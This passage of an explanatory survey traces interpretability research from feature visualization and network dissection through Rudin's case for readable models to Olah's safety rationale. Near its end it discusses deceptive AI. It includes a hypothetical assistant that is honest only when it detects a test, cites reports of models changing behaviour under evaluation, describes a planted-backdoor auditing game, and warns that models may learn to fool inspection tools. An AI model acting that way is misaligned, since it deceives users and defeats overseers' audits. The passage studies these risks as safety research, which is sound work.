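where a(x) is the unit's activation for image x, ‖x‖ is the length of x (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) and ρ is the average length of the training images. Without the limit, the program could often raise the activation just by making the pixel values larger. For a unit in the first layer, the best image is simply a picture of the unit's own weights, because a weighted sum is highest when the pixels are in proportion to the weights. Deeper units have no such shortcut.

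Erhan and colleagues tried the method on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12-pixel-wide patches of natural scenes. For some third-layer units it produced shapes resembling digits, and for others it produced corners. The team started the search from nine different noise images and was surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern. This did not hold for patches 20 pixels wide.

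Later researchers mostly replaced the fixed length with a penalty R(x) for images that look unnatural:

x* = the x that maximizes a(x) − R(x)

Simonyan and colleagues applied this to the output units of a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. They penalized large pixel values with the term λ‖x‖² and started from a blank image instead of noise. They maximized the score for a class rather than its probability, because the probability also rises when the scores of other classes fall. For example, a program could raise the probability of "dog" by removing anything that looked like a cat.

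### DeepDream

In June 2015 the Google researchers Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka published much more striking pictures in *Inceptionism*. The search gave poor results by itself, but it turned noise into recognisable bananas when they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs.

Mordvintsev and colleagues also showed how such pictures might expose a fault. The images that one network produced for "dumbbell" all had a muscular arm attached. The researchers suggested that the network might never have been trained on a picture of a dumbbell without someone holding it. An accuracy score would not reveal this if the test photographs contained arms too. The images show that arms raise the score for "dumbbell", but not how much the network depends on them. Measuring that would require testing the network on photographs of dumbbells without arms.

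DeepDream, the technique that made these pictures famous, starts from an ordinary photograph and amplifies whatever a whole layer already detects in it. The quantity to maximize is the sum of the squared activations of all the units in the layer,

Σ aₖ(x)², whose gradient is 2 Σ aₖ(x) × ∂aₖ/∂x

so each unit influences the next step in proportion to how active it already is. If a cloud slightly activates units that respond to birds, the program makes the cloud a little more like a bird. Those units become more active and have more influence on the next step, and eventually there is a detailed bird in the sky. Lower layers produce strokes and simple ornaments, while higher ones produce whole objects. After questions from programmers and artists, the three released their code as *DeepDream* (2015). As an explanation, a DeepDream image is rather weak. It gives an impression of how abstract a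 layer's features are, but it mixes many units together and depends on the starting photograph.

### Getting rid of the noise

Most of the work on these images focused on the penalty. Without one, the search usually produces fine-grained, meaningless patterns that activate the unit strongly but do not show what activates it in ordinary photographs. These patterns are closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them.

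Two groups offered partial explanations for the patterns. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, found that first-layer units for coarse edges had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for units for the finest edges. A later unit that uses both may need much larger weights on the fine-edge units, and the gradient passes back through those weights. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, noted that layers that shrink the grid of activations leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

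Yosinski and colleagues cleaned up the image after each step instead of subtracting a penalty:

x ← r(x + η × ∂a/∂x)

Here η is the step size and r is an operation that makes the image slightly more natural. They used the first four operations in this table, and later researchers added the rest.

| Change to the search | What it fixed |
|---|---|
| Shrink all the pixel values slightly | A few extreme pixels dominated the image |
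| Blur the image | Fine speckle covered it |
| Set faint pixels to zero | Patterns filled areas that the unit did not need |
| Set pixels with little effect on the unit to zero | The same fault, judged by effect instead of brightness |
| Shift, rotate and rescale the image at random | Some patterns worked only in one exact position |
| Adjust broad and fine patterns separately instead of single pixels | The search favoured fine detail and progressed slowly |
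| Search only among images that a second trained network can generate | The images did not look like photographs |

Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four. They reported that a person could nearly always guess a class from its images, but researchers didn't test how much other people learn from such pictures until later. *Feature Visualization* combined small random changes to the image with separate adjustments to broad and fine patterns. At each of 2,560 steps, the program shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5 percent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again.

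Each remedy has a drawback. Blurring removes real edges along with the speckle. A second network gives the most realistic images, but nobody can be sure which network a detail comes from. If a picture of a banana has a stem, the second network may have added it because bananas have stems. The most realistic images can therefore be the weakest evidence, so Olah and colleagues mostly avoided them.

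### Units that respond to more than one thing

A good image can still give an incomplete account of a unit. Suppose a unit computes

a(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂)

where x₁ measures how much an image resembles a cat's face and x₂ how much it resembles a car. Neither can be negative, and the search keeps the length fixed, so x₁² + x₂² = 1.

| Input | x₁ (cat) | x₂ (car) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
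| Car only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal mixture | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The unit is most active when only one input is present. If the starting noise is (0.8, 0.6), the activation depends only on x₁, so the gradient is (1, 0). A step of 0.5 leads to (1.3, 0.6), which is rescaled to (0.91, 0.42). Further steps lead to (1, 0), a pure cat. A search that started from (0.6, 0.8) would end at a pure car. Each image correctly shows something the unit responds to, but someone who saw only the cat would not expect the unit to respond to a car.

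Some units in real networks respond to more than one kind of thing. Olah and colleagues found a unit in GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier, that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. In a different network, Yosinski and colleagues found a channel that also responded to flowers on a blanket, although the nine training images that activated it most suggested that it detected dog faces. The training images that activate a unit most can therefore be as incomplete a guide to what it responds to as a generated image.

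One remedy is to start the search in several places. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, grouped similar training photographs of a class and averaged 15 from each group to make a starting image. For a "grocery store" unit, this gave separate pictures of rows of produce, a cashier and the front of a shop. But the starting images come from existing photographs, so the method may miss other things that activate the unit.

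*Feature Visualization* tried a simpler approach, which is to generate several images at once and penalize them for being alike. For two images p and q, the toy version maximizes

a(p) + a(q) − λ cos(p, q)

where cos(p, q) is 1 if the two images are the same and 0 if they have nothing in common. Two cats score 1 + 1 − λ, and a cat and a car score 1 + 1 − 0. The search therefore does best with one of each, however small λ is, as long as it is above zero.

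For real images, Olah and colleagues compared which channels are active together. For each image they computed a table G, whose entry for channels i and j is

Gᵢⱼ = Σ (activation of channel i) × (activation of channel j), summed over all positions

They then added a diversity term to the quantity being maximized:

C = −Σ cos(Gₚ, G_q), summed over all pairs of different images p and q

The diversity term adds up over positions, so moving the same cat to another corner hardly counts as a difference. In one case, the ordinary method produced an image with eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some of the images had no eyes and one had upward curves, but they all had fur. Real photographs confirmed that the unit responded mostly to the texture of fur. One photograph that activated it showed a spoon of similar texture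 and colour.

The diversity term can also produce differences that have nothing to do with the unit. Suppose a unit responds only to cats, so that a = x₁, and λ is 2. Two cats score 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, while a cat and a car score 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. The search would then select the cat and the car, even though the car does not activate the unit. Olah and colleagues reported a milder version, in which unrelated details such as eyes appeared. They also concluded from the unit for cats, foxes and cars that single units may not be the right pieces to study.

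### Network dissection

Someone still has to look at each generated image and decide what it shows, which takes a long time for a network with thousands of units. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated this step. They combined several sets of photographs in which people had marked the pixels belonging to objects, parts, materials and so on, which gave them 1,197 concepts. For each unit, their program finds the positions with the highest 0.5 percent of activations across all the photographs, and compares these active regions with the regions marked for each concept. The score is

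IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one of them)

where IoU stands for intersection over union. The unit receives the label of the concept with the highest score and counts as a detector if that score is above 0.04.

That threshold is low enough that a unit can count as a lamp detector even though 80 percent of its active area is not on a lamp. If the unit's active regions cover 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 3,000 and the overlap is 200, the score is 200 / 3,800, or about 0.05, which is above the threshold. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

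They also asked people to check the labels for AlexNet, an image network with five convolutional layers, which they had trained to recognise kinds of places. The last two columns give the share of labels people accepted, counting only the units they could interpret.

| Layer | Units people could interpret | Labels written by people | Labels from network dissection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
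| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, sorted these units by type. From the first layer to the last, colour units fell from 36 to 12 and object units rose from 2 to 114. This fits the common view that networks recognise objects by combining simpler patterns.

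Network dissection needs a list of concepts, as Hayes and Shah's robot needed predicates, and it can only label a unit with a concept on that list. People described one unit as detecting windows, but the program labelled it "chequered". A unit that detects something not on the list will appear to detect nothing much.

Having a score allowed the team to test whether single units are special. An earlier study had found that random mixtures of units were just as meaningful as the units themselves. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 activations in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures that preserved all the information. With two units, such a mixture might be

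b₁ = 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂ and b₂ = −0.8a₁ + 0.6a₂

The next layer can undo this mixing exactly, so the network can still give the same outputs. But the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent. Single units therefore match human concepts much more often than random mixtures do, at least in this network. The result also complicates DARPA's assumed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, since the two versions of the network were equally accurate but one was far easier to interpret.

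A label does not show that the network uses the unit. In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, a larger network that sorts scenes into 365 classes. Its last convolutional layer has 512 units, which matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit detected airplanes although no training label mentioned them. The team then forced chosen units to output zero and measured how well the network could distinguish ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing would give 50 percent:

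| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

The four most important units for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the top 20 lowered accuracy across all classes only slightly, from 53.3 to 52.6 percent. This is much stronger evidence than a picture or a label, because it comes from changing the network and measuring the result. It shows that these units matter for recognising ski resorts, but a unit labelled "snow" may also respond to other white things, and the experiment does not show which of these the network relies on.

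### Joining the pictures to attribution

Removing units one by one is slow, and it does not explain a particular decision. Google's post *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) acknowledged that the previous year's pictures had not shown how units "actually connect to what the network does in practice". Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues combined the pictures with attribution in the article that the post announced, which has the same title.

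For a photograph of a Labrador, their software lists the most active channels in a layer and shows a generated image next to each. A reader sees a floppy ear, a snout and some fur instead of channel numbers. The team preferred pictures to words because GoogLeNet has several channels for floppy ears, which seem to differ in how droopy or long the ears are. The software then estimates how much each unit contributed to the score S for a class:

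contribution of unit k = aₖ × ∂S/∂aₖ

For example, if a floppy-ear unit has an activation of 4 and the score for "Labrador retriever" rises by 0.3 for each extra unit of activation, the contribution is 1.2. Adding up these contributions over all positions gives the contribution of the whole channel. Grad-CAM used similar quantities but combined the channels into one heat map, so the viewer could not tell that the floppy-ear channel had contributed. The new software could also use the formula to estimate how much a channel in one hidden layer, such as one for fur, contributed to a channel in another, such as one for dog heads.

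The result was too much to read because a layer has hundreds of channels and tens of thousands of units. The software therefore gathered units that were active together into a few groups and showed a picture for each group, but new groups had to be made for each photograph.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledges its weaknesses. The team chose GoogLeNet because its units seemed unusually meaningful, but some of them still responded to unrelated things. The team also doubted the available attribution methods, although they thought attribution was reliable between neighbouring layers, where the calculation is nearly a weighted sum.

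Even there, attribution does not reveal how the network computes one feature from others, because different rules can give equal contributions, as with the two fire alarms. Suppose a dog-head unit takes its inputs from a fur unit and a snout unit, and both have an activation of 1 for this photograph. Here are two rules it might follow:

| Rule | Contribution of fur | Contribution of snout | Activation with fur alone |
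|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(fur + snout) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(fur + snout − 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The contributions do not show that the second unit requires a snout as well as fur. A third input, such as a cat's ear with a weight of −2, would also be missing from the explanation, because its activation and therefore its contribution are zero in a photograph of a dog. In a photograph of a cat, however, it would switch the unit off. To find the −1 and the −2, someone has to read the network's weights and work out what they do, as researchers later did when they began tracing circuits.

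## The view that opaque models should be replaced rather than explained

Roboticists, DARPA's teams and vision researchers mostly accepted opaque models and tried to explain them. From 2016, several machine-learning researchers objected to this approach. Some complained that nobody had settled what "interpretable" meant or how to test for it. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, went further and argued that people should make important decisions with models they can read, which need no separate explanation.

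### Several aims under one word

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that papers often called models interpretable without defining the word. Lipton argued that people ask for an interpretation when a model's test score leaves out something they care about. What it leaves out varies, and Lipton found five aims in the literature:

- Trust. If this only means confidence that a model is accurate, an accuracy test is enough. It can also mean willingness to hand over control, and then it matters whether the model fails on cases that people would get right.
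- Causality. Scientists hope that the patterns in a model will suggest causes they can test by experiment.
- Transferability. Users want to know whether the model will still work when conditions change.
- Informativeness. A doctor may want to see similar past cases as well as a diagnosis.
- Fair decisions. Someone whom a bank refuses a loan needs reasons that they can contest.

Lipton's example for transferability is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The prediction matched the data because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, the hospital would have withdrawn the care that kept the risk low. An explanation that serves one aim can be useless for another. For example, a list of similar patients may help a doctor with a diagnosis, but it would not reveal the model's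 mistake about asthma.

Lipton also separated transparency, or knowing how a model works, from post hoc explanations such as captions, saliency maps and examples similar to the input. A model can be transparent in three ways. It is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training procedure well enough, for instance, to prove that it always reaches the same solution.

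A weighted sum of three familiar inputs has all three properties. Nobody could simulate one with 10,000 inputs, and one whose inputs are elaborate combinations of other measurements is not decomposable. Lipton concluded that linear models are not automatically more interpretable than neural networks, and that a compact network could be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules. Even a clearly labelled weight can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age.

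Post hoc explanations can be produced without sacrificing the model's accuracy. However, Lipton warned that developers who adjust explanations until people like them may, intentionally or not, end up with "misleading but plausible explanations". He compared this to university admissions, where officials may credit "leadership" or "originality" for decisions that reflect racial or gender discrimination. The Frogger commentary system that Ehsan and colleagues trained carries this risk, as does any programme that measures success by user satisfaction alone.

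### A test for each claim

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that researchers judged interpretability by "you'll know it when you see it". They did not think every system needed it. A machine that sorts letters by postcode can do without explanations, because mistakes are minor and people have tested such machines thoroughly. Explanations become useful when nobody can write down everything the system ought to do, as with a car that will meet situations its engineers could not list. Doshi-Velez and Kim asked researchers to match each claim to one of three levels of evaluation:

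| Level | Who takes part | What they do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts | The real task, or part of it | Doctors diagnose patients with the system's explanations, and again with explanations written by people |
| Human-grounded | Anyone | A simplified task | Participants read an explanation and predict the model's output, or work out what would change it |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | A calculation that stands in for a test with people | A program counts the rules in a model |

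Functionally grounded evaluations, which measure a proxy instead of testing people, depend on earlier studies with people. Counting rules is evidence of interpretability only if somebody has already shown that people understand short lists better than long ones. The word counts for the CoBots' narrations were also functionally grounded. The same requirement applies to those who want to replace opaque models, since a short model may still confuse the people who have to use it.

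### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that explanations of black box models "must be wrong." If a company explains a complicated model f with a simpler model g, and g gives the same output as f for every input, the company could throw f away and use g. If it still needs f, then g must be wrong for some inputs. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and that person usually has no way to find out.

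Even if g agreed with the original model's outputs, it might not explain them, because it can compute them differently. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. The formula assumed that the score changes with age in a straight line. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, found that it does not seem to, and that once they allowed for a curve, COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race. Black defendants in the data were younger on average, so a formula that models age incorrectly can attribute an effect of age to race.

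An explanation can also be correct but leave out too much. Rudin shows two heat maps for a photograph of a husky, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

These problems might be worth accepting if black boxes were much more accurate than models people can read. Rudin argued that they usually are not much more accurate on structured data, meaning tables of meaningful entries such as age, income or blood pressure. She concluded that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions based on such data. If COMPAS were readable, for example, a judge could see that it does not include the seriousness of the current charge, and allow for that.

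### Three rules against 130 questions

The replacement that Rudin offered for COMPAS came from CORELS, a program that searches for the best short list of if-then rules. As *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) explains, it minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of adding a rule. The researchers used records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, and set λ to 0.005. With about 6,200 people in each training set, a rule had to correct roughly 31 more predictions to earn its place. A typical result was:

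1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict none.

Across ten test sets, the rule lists averaged 66.5 percent accuracy and COMPAS 66.0 percent, effectively a tie. COMPAS requires answers to more than 130 questions. If clerks mistype 1 percent of answers, the chance of at least one error on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 percent. The short rule list is not obviously fairer, since both methods wrongly flagged Black defendants much more often than white ones, but anyone can read its rules and argue about them.

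COMPAS is an imperfect example for this argument, as Rudin partly acknowledges. Experts designed it without machine learning, and its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it. The comparison therefore shows that a secret model could be replaced, but not that a complex one could. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) addressed this gap by comparing complex and interpretable models on 12 recidivism problems, using data from Florida and Kentucky. The complex models were not significantly better on any of them.

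Reoffending may be hard to predict. Predicting that nobody will reoffend would be right for 54 percent of the Broward County defendants. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an earlier experiment in which 400 people recruited online read short descriptions of defendants and predicted correctly 62 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. If no method does much better than this, we would expect simple and complex models to tie, and the tie is weak evidence about problems where high accuracy is possible.

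### Is there a trade-off?

Rudin called the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth and criticized DARPA's graph of it, which plotted no data. She asked whether it was fair to compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. In *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015) found that two older, standard decision-tree programs could not produce models that were both accurate and readable, whereas a newer method that adds up a few whole-number points matched the best black-box models in many uses.

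Readable models can end up more accurate than opaque ones. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid from records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent. The larger gains came when the team interpreted its models, found errors in the data and tried again.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why simple models so often do well. For many data sets, a large number of different models are nearly equally accurate, and a larger collection of such models is more likely to include a simple one. Noise makes the collection larger. In Broward County, each test set had about 690 people, so chance would typically move an accuracy of 66 percent by about 1.8 points, and models that differ in accuracy by less than that are hard to tell apart.

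The same theory also limits where the claim applies. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so the data contain little noise and the difference between a good model and a mediocre one is easier to see. Rudin accepts that complicated neural networks dominate computer vision and language for this reason. Control from camera images has a similar difficulty, because a system that follows a rule about pedestrians still needs a neural network to detect them.

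For images, Rudin's group has tried a compromise. Its network learns prototypes, which are parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. To classify a new bird, it measures how closely parts of the picture resemble each prototype and adds up the weighted similarities. These networks have been about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from, and the explanation is part of the calculation itself. But the network also learns what counts as similar, so a user who sees two matching heads does not know whether it compared their shape, their colour or something else.

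Evidence from other fields is mixed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 drug-research problems in which opaque models were slightly more accurate. A study of public-policy problems found no direct trade-off, but it also found that supposedly interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain, as Doshi-Velez and Kim had warned. Training time can also be a drawback. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets and found that models designed to be very sparse took significantly longer to train.

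### When an approximation is good enough

Rudin's logical point holds for a simple model meant to imitate a complicated one everywhere, but such a model may still be useful. People can navigate with maps that leave out most of the landscape because they know roughly what the maps omit. Similarly, an explanation that is wrong for one patient in ten could help a doctor who knew that the errors fell mainly among, say, children under two. But users seldom get this information. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) argues that approximate explanations can help clinicians understand roughly how a system behaves, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. Whether they do so in practice has to be tested by experiment.

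This defence assumes that whoever supplies the explanation wants it to be accurate, but a bank defending a refused loan may not. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) points out that many different explanations can fit the same decision, so the bank can choose a convenient one without anyone detecting it. To deal with this case, Rudin proposes that a government could forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal would make sellers report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task, so that buyers could see what they gain from the opaque model.

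### Networks designed to be readable

In AIhub's August 2026 interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin had no objection to black boxes for tasks where errors matter little or a person can correct the output, such as outlining organs in a scan. She said "we currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable", because nobody knows what interpretability means for them.

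One company had already proposed an answer in February: Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced what it called the first inherently interpretable language model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe the model, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights). They built a library of more than 33,000 concepts, labelled the training text with them, and trained the model to pass its information through a layer of concepts just before the output. The score for each possible next word is then a sum:

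score = contributions of all the concepts + a remainder

For example, the score for "goal" might be 2.1 from "football", 0.6 from "news reports" and a remainder of 0.4. Switching off "football" in that layer would lower the score by exactly 2.1. Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In tests across a thousandfold range of computation, the penalty for adding concepts stayed small and did not grow.

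An online forum post, also called *Steerling-8B*, objected that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. The sum largely answers this objection for the final step, where each concept's contribution is exact. The labels are less certain. Madsen and colleagues note that a concept labelled "sports" might also carry hidden information about gender, and its contribution would still be numerically correct. They do not claim that people can understand the whole model, and the layers that determine which concepts are present remain opaque.

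In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the inside of the model readable as well. They trained small transformers, the type of network used for language models, on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few connections to trace.

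One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The team found that 12 small components and 9 connections were enough. One unit detects a quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. Across 20 such tasks, the parts needed were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well. The team also found that one model tracked nested lists by averaging over everything it had read. They predicted that a long list would dilute the signal, and the model did make mistakes on long lists. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the surviving weights one at a time, which is not true of ordinary networks.

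This is much closer to a readable network than anything Rudin had for language. But Gao and colleagues examined only three tasks in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They describe such models as extremely inefficient and "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". They have therefore begun training sparse models as readable stand-ins for ordinary ones, with a translator between the two at each layer. Rudin's objection applies to these stand-ins, because the readable model only approximates the one people use.

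## The view that the network itself should be reverse engineered

Gao and colleagues got readable networks by removing almost all of the weights during training. Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind DeepDream and *Feature Visualization*, wanted to translate an ordinary network, unchanged, into something like a computer program. Olah expected the result to be enormous, perhaps as long as the code of the Linux operating system, but thought it would be faithful to the network and people could understand it.

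Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, described this position in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), a post he wrote after long conversations with Olah, who led OpenAI's Clarity team at the time. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that could match people at most kinds of thinking. Olah replied that the post was a pretty accurate description of his views.

### The safety case

Hubinger lists four benefits in Olah's order of importance, starting with auditing. Before releasing a system, its developers could check what it had learned, and if they found something dangerous, they could discard it and train another. Olah's team practised this with a game. One researcher alters a network, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another must find the change by examining the network's insides, without looking at the pictures it gets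 wrong. The change is a simple backdoor, so the game tests whether a method can reveal an unknown fault.

Olah also hoped that engineers would start to design networks deliberately instead of by trial and error. Someone who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one. Once they have seen an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, they will notice when nobody has done so.

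The third benefit was for training. People could reward a network for reaching its answer in a good way, much as teachers ask students to show their work. Olah and colleagues had suggested this in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, but warned that the network might learn to fool them by looking good in their software. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compares these tools to a hidden exam that checks whether training has worked, and says developers should be very hesitant to train on the results. Using the tools for training conflicts with using them for audits, because a good audit means much less once a developer has trained the network to look good in it.

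The last benefit was learning from the network. Olah imagined a "microscope AI", which would only learn to predict data and never act in the world. People would look inside it to learn what it had discovered. For example, a microscope would give linguists the knowledge of language behind translations like Google Translate's. Olah doubted that microscopes could compete with systems that act.

The case for auditing is strongest when a system might behave well for bad reasons. In the 2021 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah described a model that does the right thing while its underlying algorithm is trying to get reward from people rather than help them. Developers can test a system only in situations that somebody thought of. *Interpretability*, a call for research proposals that Olah wrote for Open Philanthropy the same year, therefore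 asked for methods that would let auditors catch safety problems nobody had anticipated. *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021) adds that with a reasonably complete account of a network's thinking, people could tell if it was behaving well only because they were watching.

Suppose a company trains two assistants. One always gives honest advice. The other gives honest advice when it detects signs of a test, and otherwise recommends whatever earns the company the most money. In every test, the two give the same advice, and both say they are honest when asked. Hayes and Shah's method would summarise their test logs in the same way. A user who expected honest advice would predict every test answer correctly, and so would have a good mental model by DARPA's measure. These methods all rely on the system's own report or its behaviour in tests, when the question is whether either can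 be trusted. Amodei compares this to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. The two assistants' weights differ, so someone who could read them could identify the second assistant before it did harm.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, cite several experiments in which language models recognised that they were being tested and adjusted their behaviour, so the second assistant is no longer purely hypothetical. But they point out that many researchers assume understanding a model makes it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested.

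In the interview, Olah described three degrees of success. In the best case, people would understand everything going on inside a powerful system. If that proved too hard, they might still understand one aspect of it, such as whether it was being manipulative, and failing that they might catch some problems some of the time. In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah said the most ambitious goal was to be able to say that a model will never deliberately do some harmful thing in any situation. Olah called this "kind of crazy" and said that nobody was near it.

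### Objections in 2019

In the comments under Hubinger's post, Wei Dai asked whether "faithful" meant that the readable version had to give exactly the same outputs as the network or only capture what was important. Gabriel Goh, a member of Olah's team, answered that it should be able to replace the network with no effect on its final accuracy, and that the team was not interested in approximations. This standard is much stricter than DARPA's, but it is still too weak for an audit. If a backdoor affects one picture in a million, a readable version without the backdoor will be practically as accurate as the original, so it would count as faithful even though it omits what the auditor needs to know.

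Ben Pace doubted that more transparency would bring more security, because software built without security in mind is very hard to secure. The auditing game partly addresses this concern, since one player tries to hide something from the other. But that player is a human colleague, and Hubinger concedes in his post that auditing may fail if the AI itself is trying to deceive the tools.

Another commenter, Raemon, worried that a little understanding might be worse than none, because it could be enough to build AGI but not enough to make it safe. Olah replied that designing networks through understanding was still far less effective than trial and error, so the research would help with safety well before it sped up AI. This argument about timing is reasonable, but Olah also described an incentive that works against it. When he asked researchers at leading groups what would make them care about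 interpretability, almost all wanted it to help them improve their models.

Others expected the approach to fail on larger networks, or on networks that work with language or learn by reinforcement. Olah thought the concern was fair, but recalled that in 2013 many people had considered vision networks impossible to understand. He also theorized that networks become easier to understand as they improve, because weak ones have to rely on confused concepts. He expected this to continue until about human level, after which networks would use concepts increasingly alien to people. The main evidence was that GoogLeNet seemed easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post about a year later, found this unconvincing, because a unit that seems to match a human concept may be doing something else. Filan also noted that Go players had learned a lot from watching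 strong Go programs but, as far as he knew, nothing from looking inside them.

### Reading a circuit from its weights

Wei Dai had proposed a first test on a toy network of 100 units. Goh replied that the team was already working through a fairly sophisticated vision model, and it published an overview four months later. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied GoogLeNet and made three claims:

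- Features are the fundamental units of neural networks. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a wheel. It corresponds to a direction, which is a weighted combination of the units in a layer and is often just one unit.
- Weights connect features into circuits. A circuit is a set of features and the weights joining them that carries out an identifiable computation, and people can study it rigorously.
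- Similar features and circuits form in different networks.

They called these claims speculative and admitted that their evidence for the third was anecdotal, such as having seen curve detectors in all four of the vision networks they illustrate.

One of their circuits detects cars. To read a unit's weights, a researcher first has to know what its inputs represent, and feature visualization helps with this. Olah compares the generated pictures to the names of variables in a program and the weights to its code. In this case the earlier units detect windows, car bodies and wheels. Because the network is convolutional, a small grid of weights joins each of them to the car unit, with one weight for each relative position. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers and only two positions:

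| Earlier unit | Weight at the top | Weight at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | 2 | −1 |
| Car body | 0 | 1 |
| Wheels | −1 | 2 |

The car unit adds up the weights of whatever is present, subtracts 2 and replaces a negative total with zero. Anyone can now work out how it will respond to different pictures:

| Picture | Calculation | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| A car | 2 + 1 + 2 − 2 | 3 |
| A car whose wheels are hidden by long grass | 2 + 1 − 2 | 1 |
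| An upside-down car | −1 + 0 − 1 − 2 | 0 |
| A house with windows at the top | 2 − 2 | 0 |
| A bicycle parked under a window | 2 + 2 − 2 | 2 |

So the unit responds to windows above wheels, and a car body strengthens the response. The last row shows a fault, because the unit responds more strongly to a bicycle under a window than to a car in long grass. A researcher could discover this from the weights without testing such a picture. As with the two fire alarms, attributions for an ordinary car would not reveal how the unit combines its inputs.

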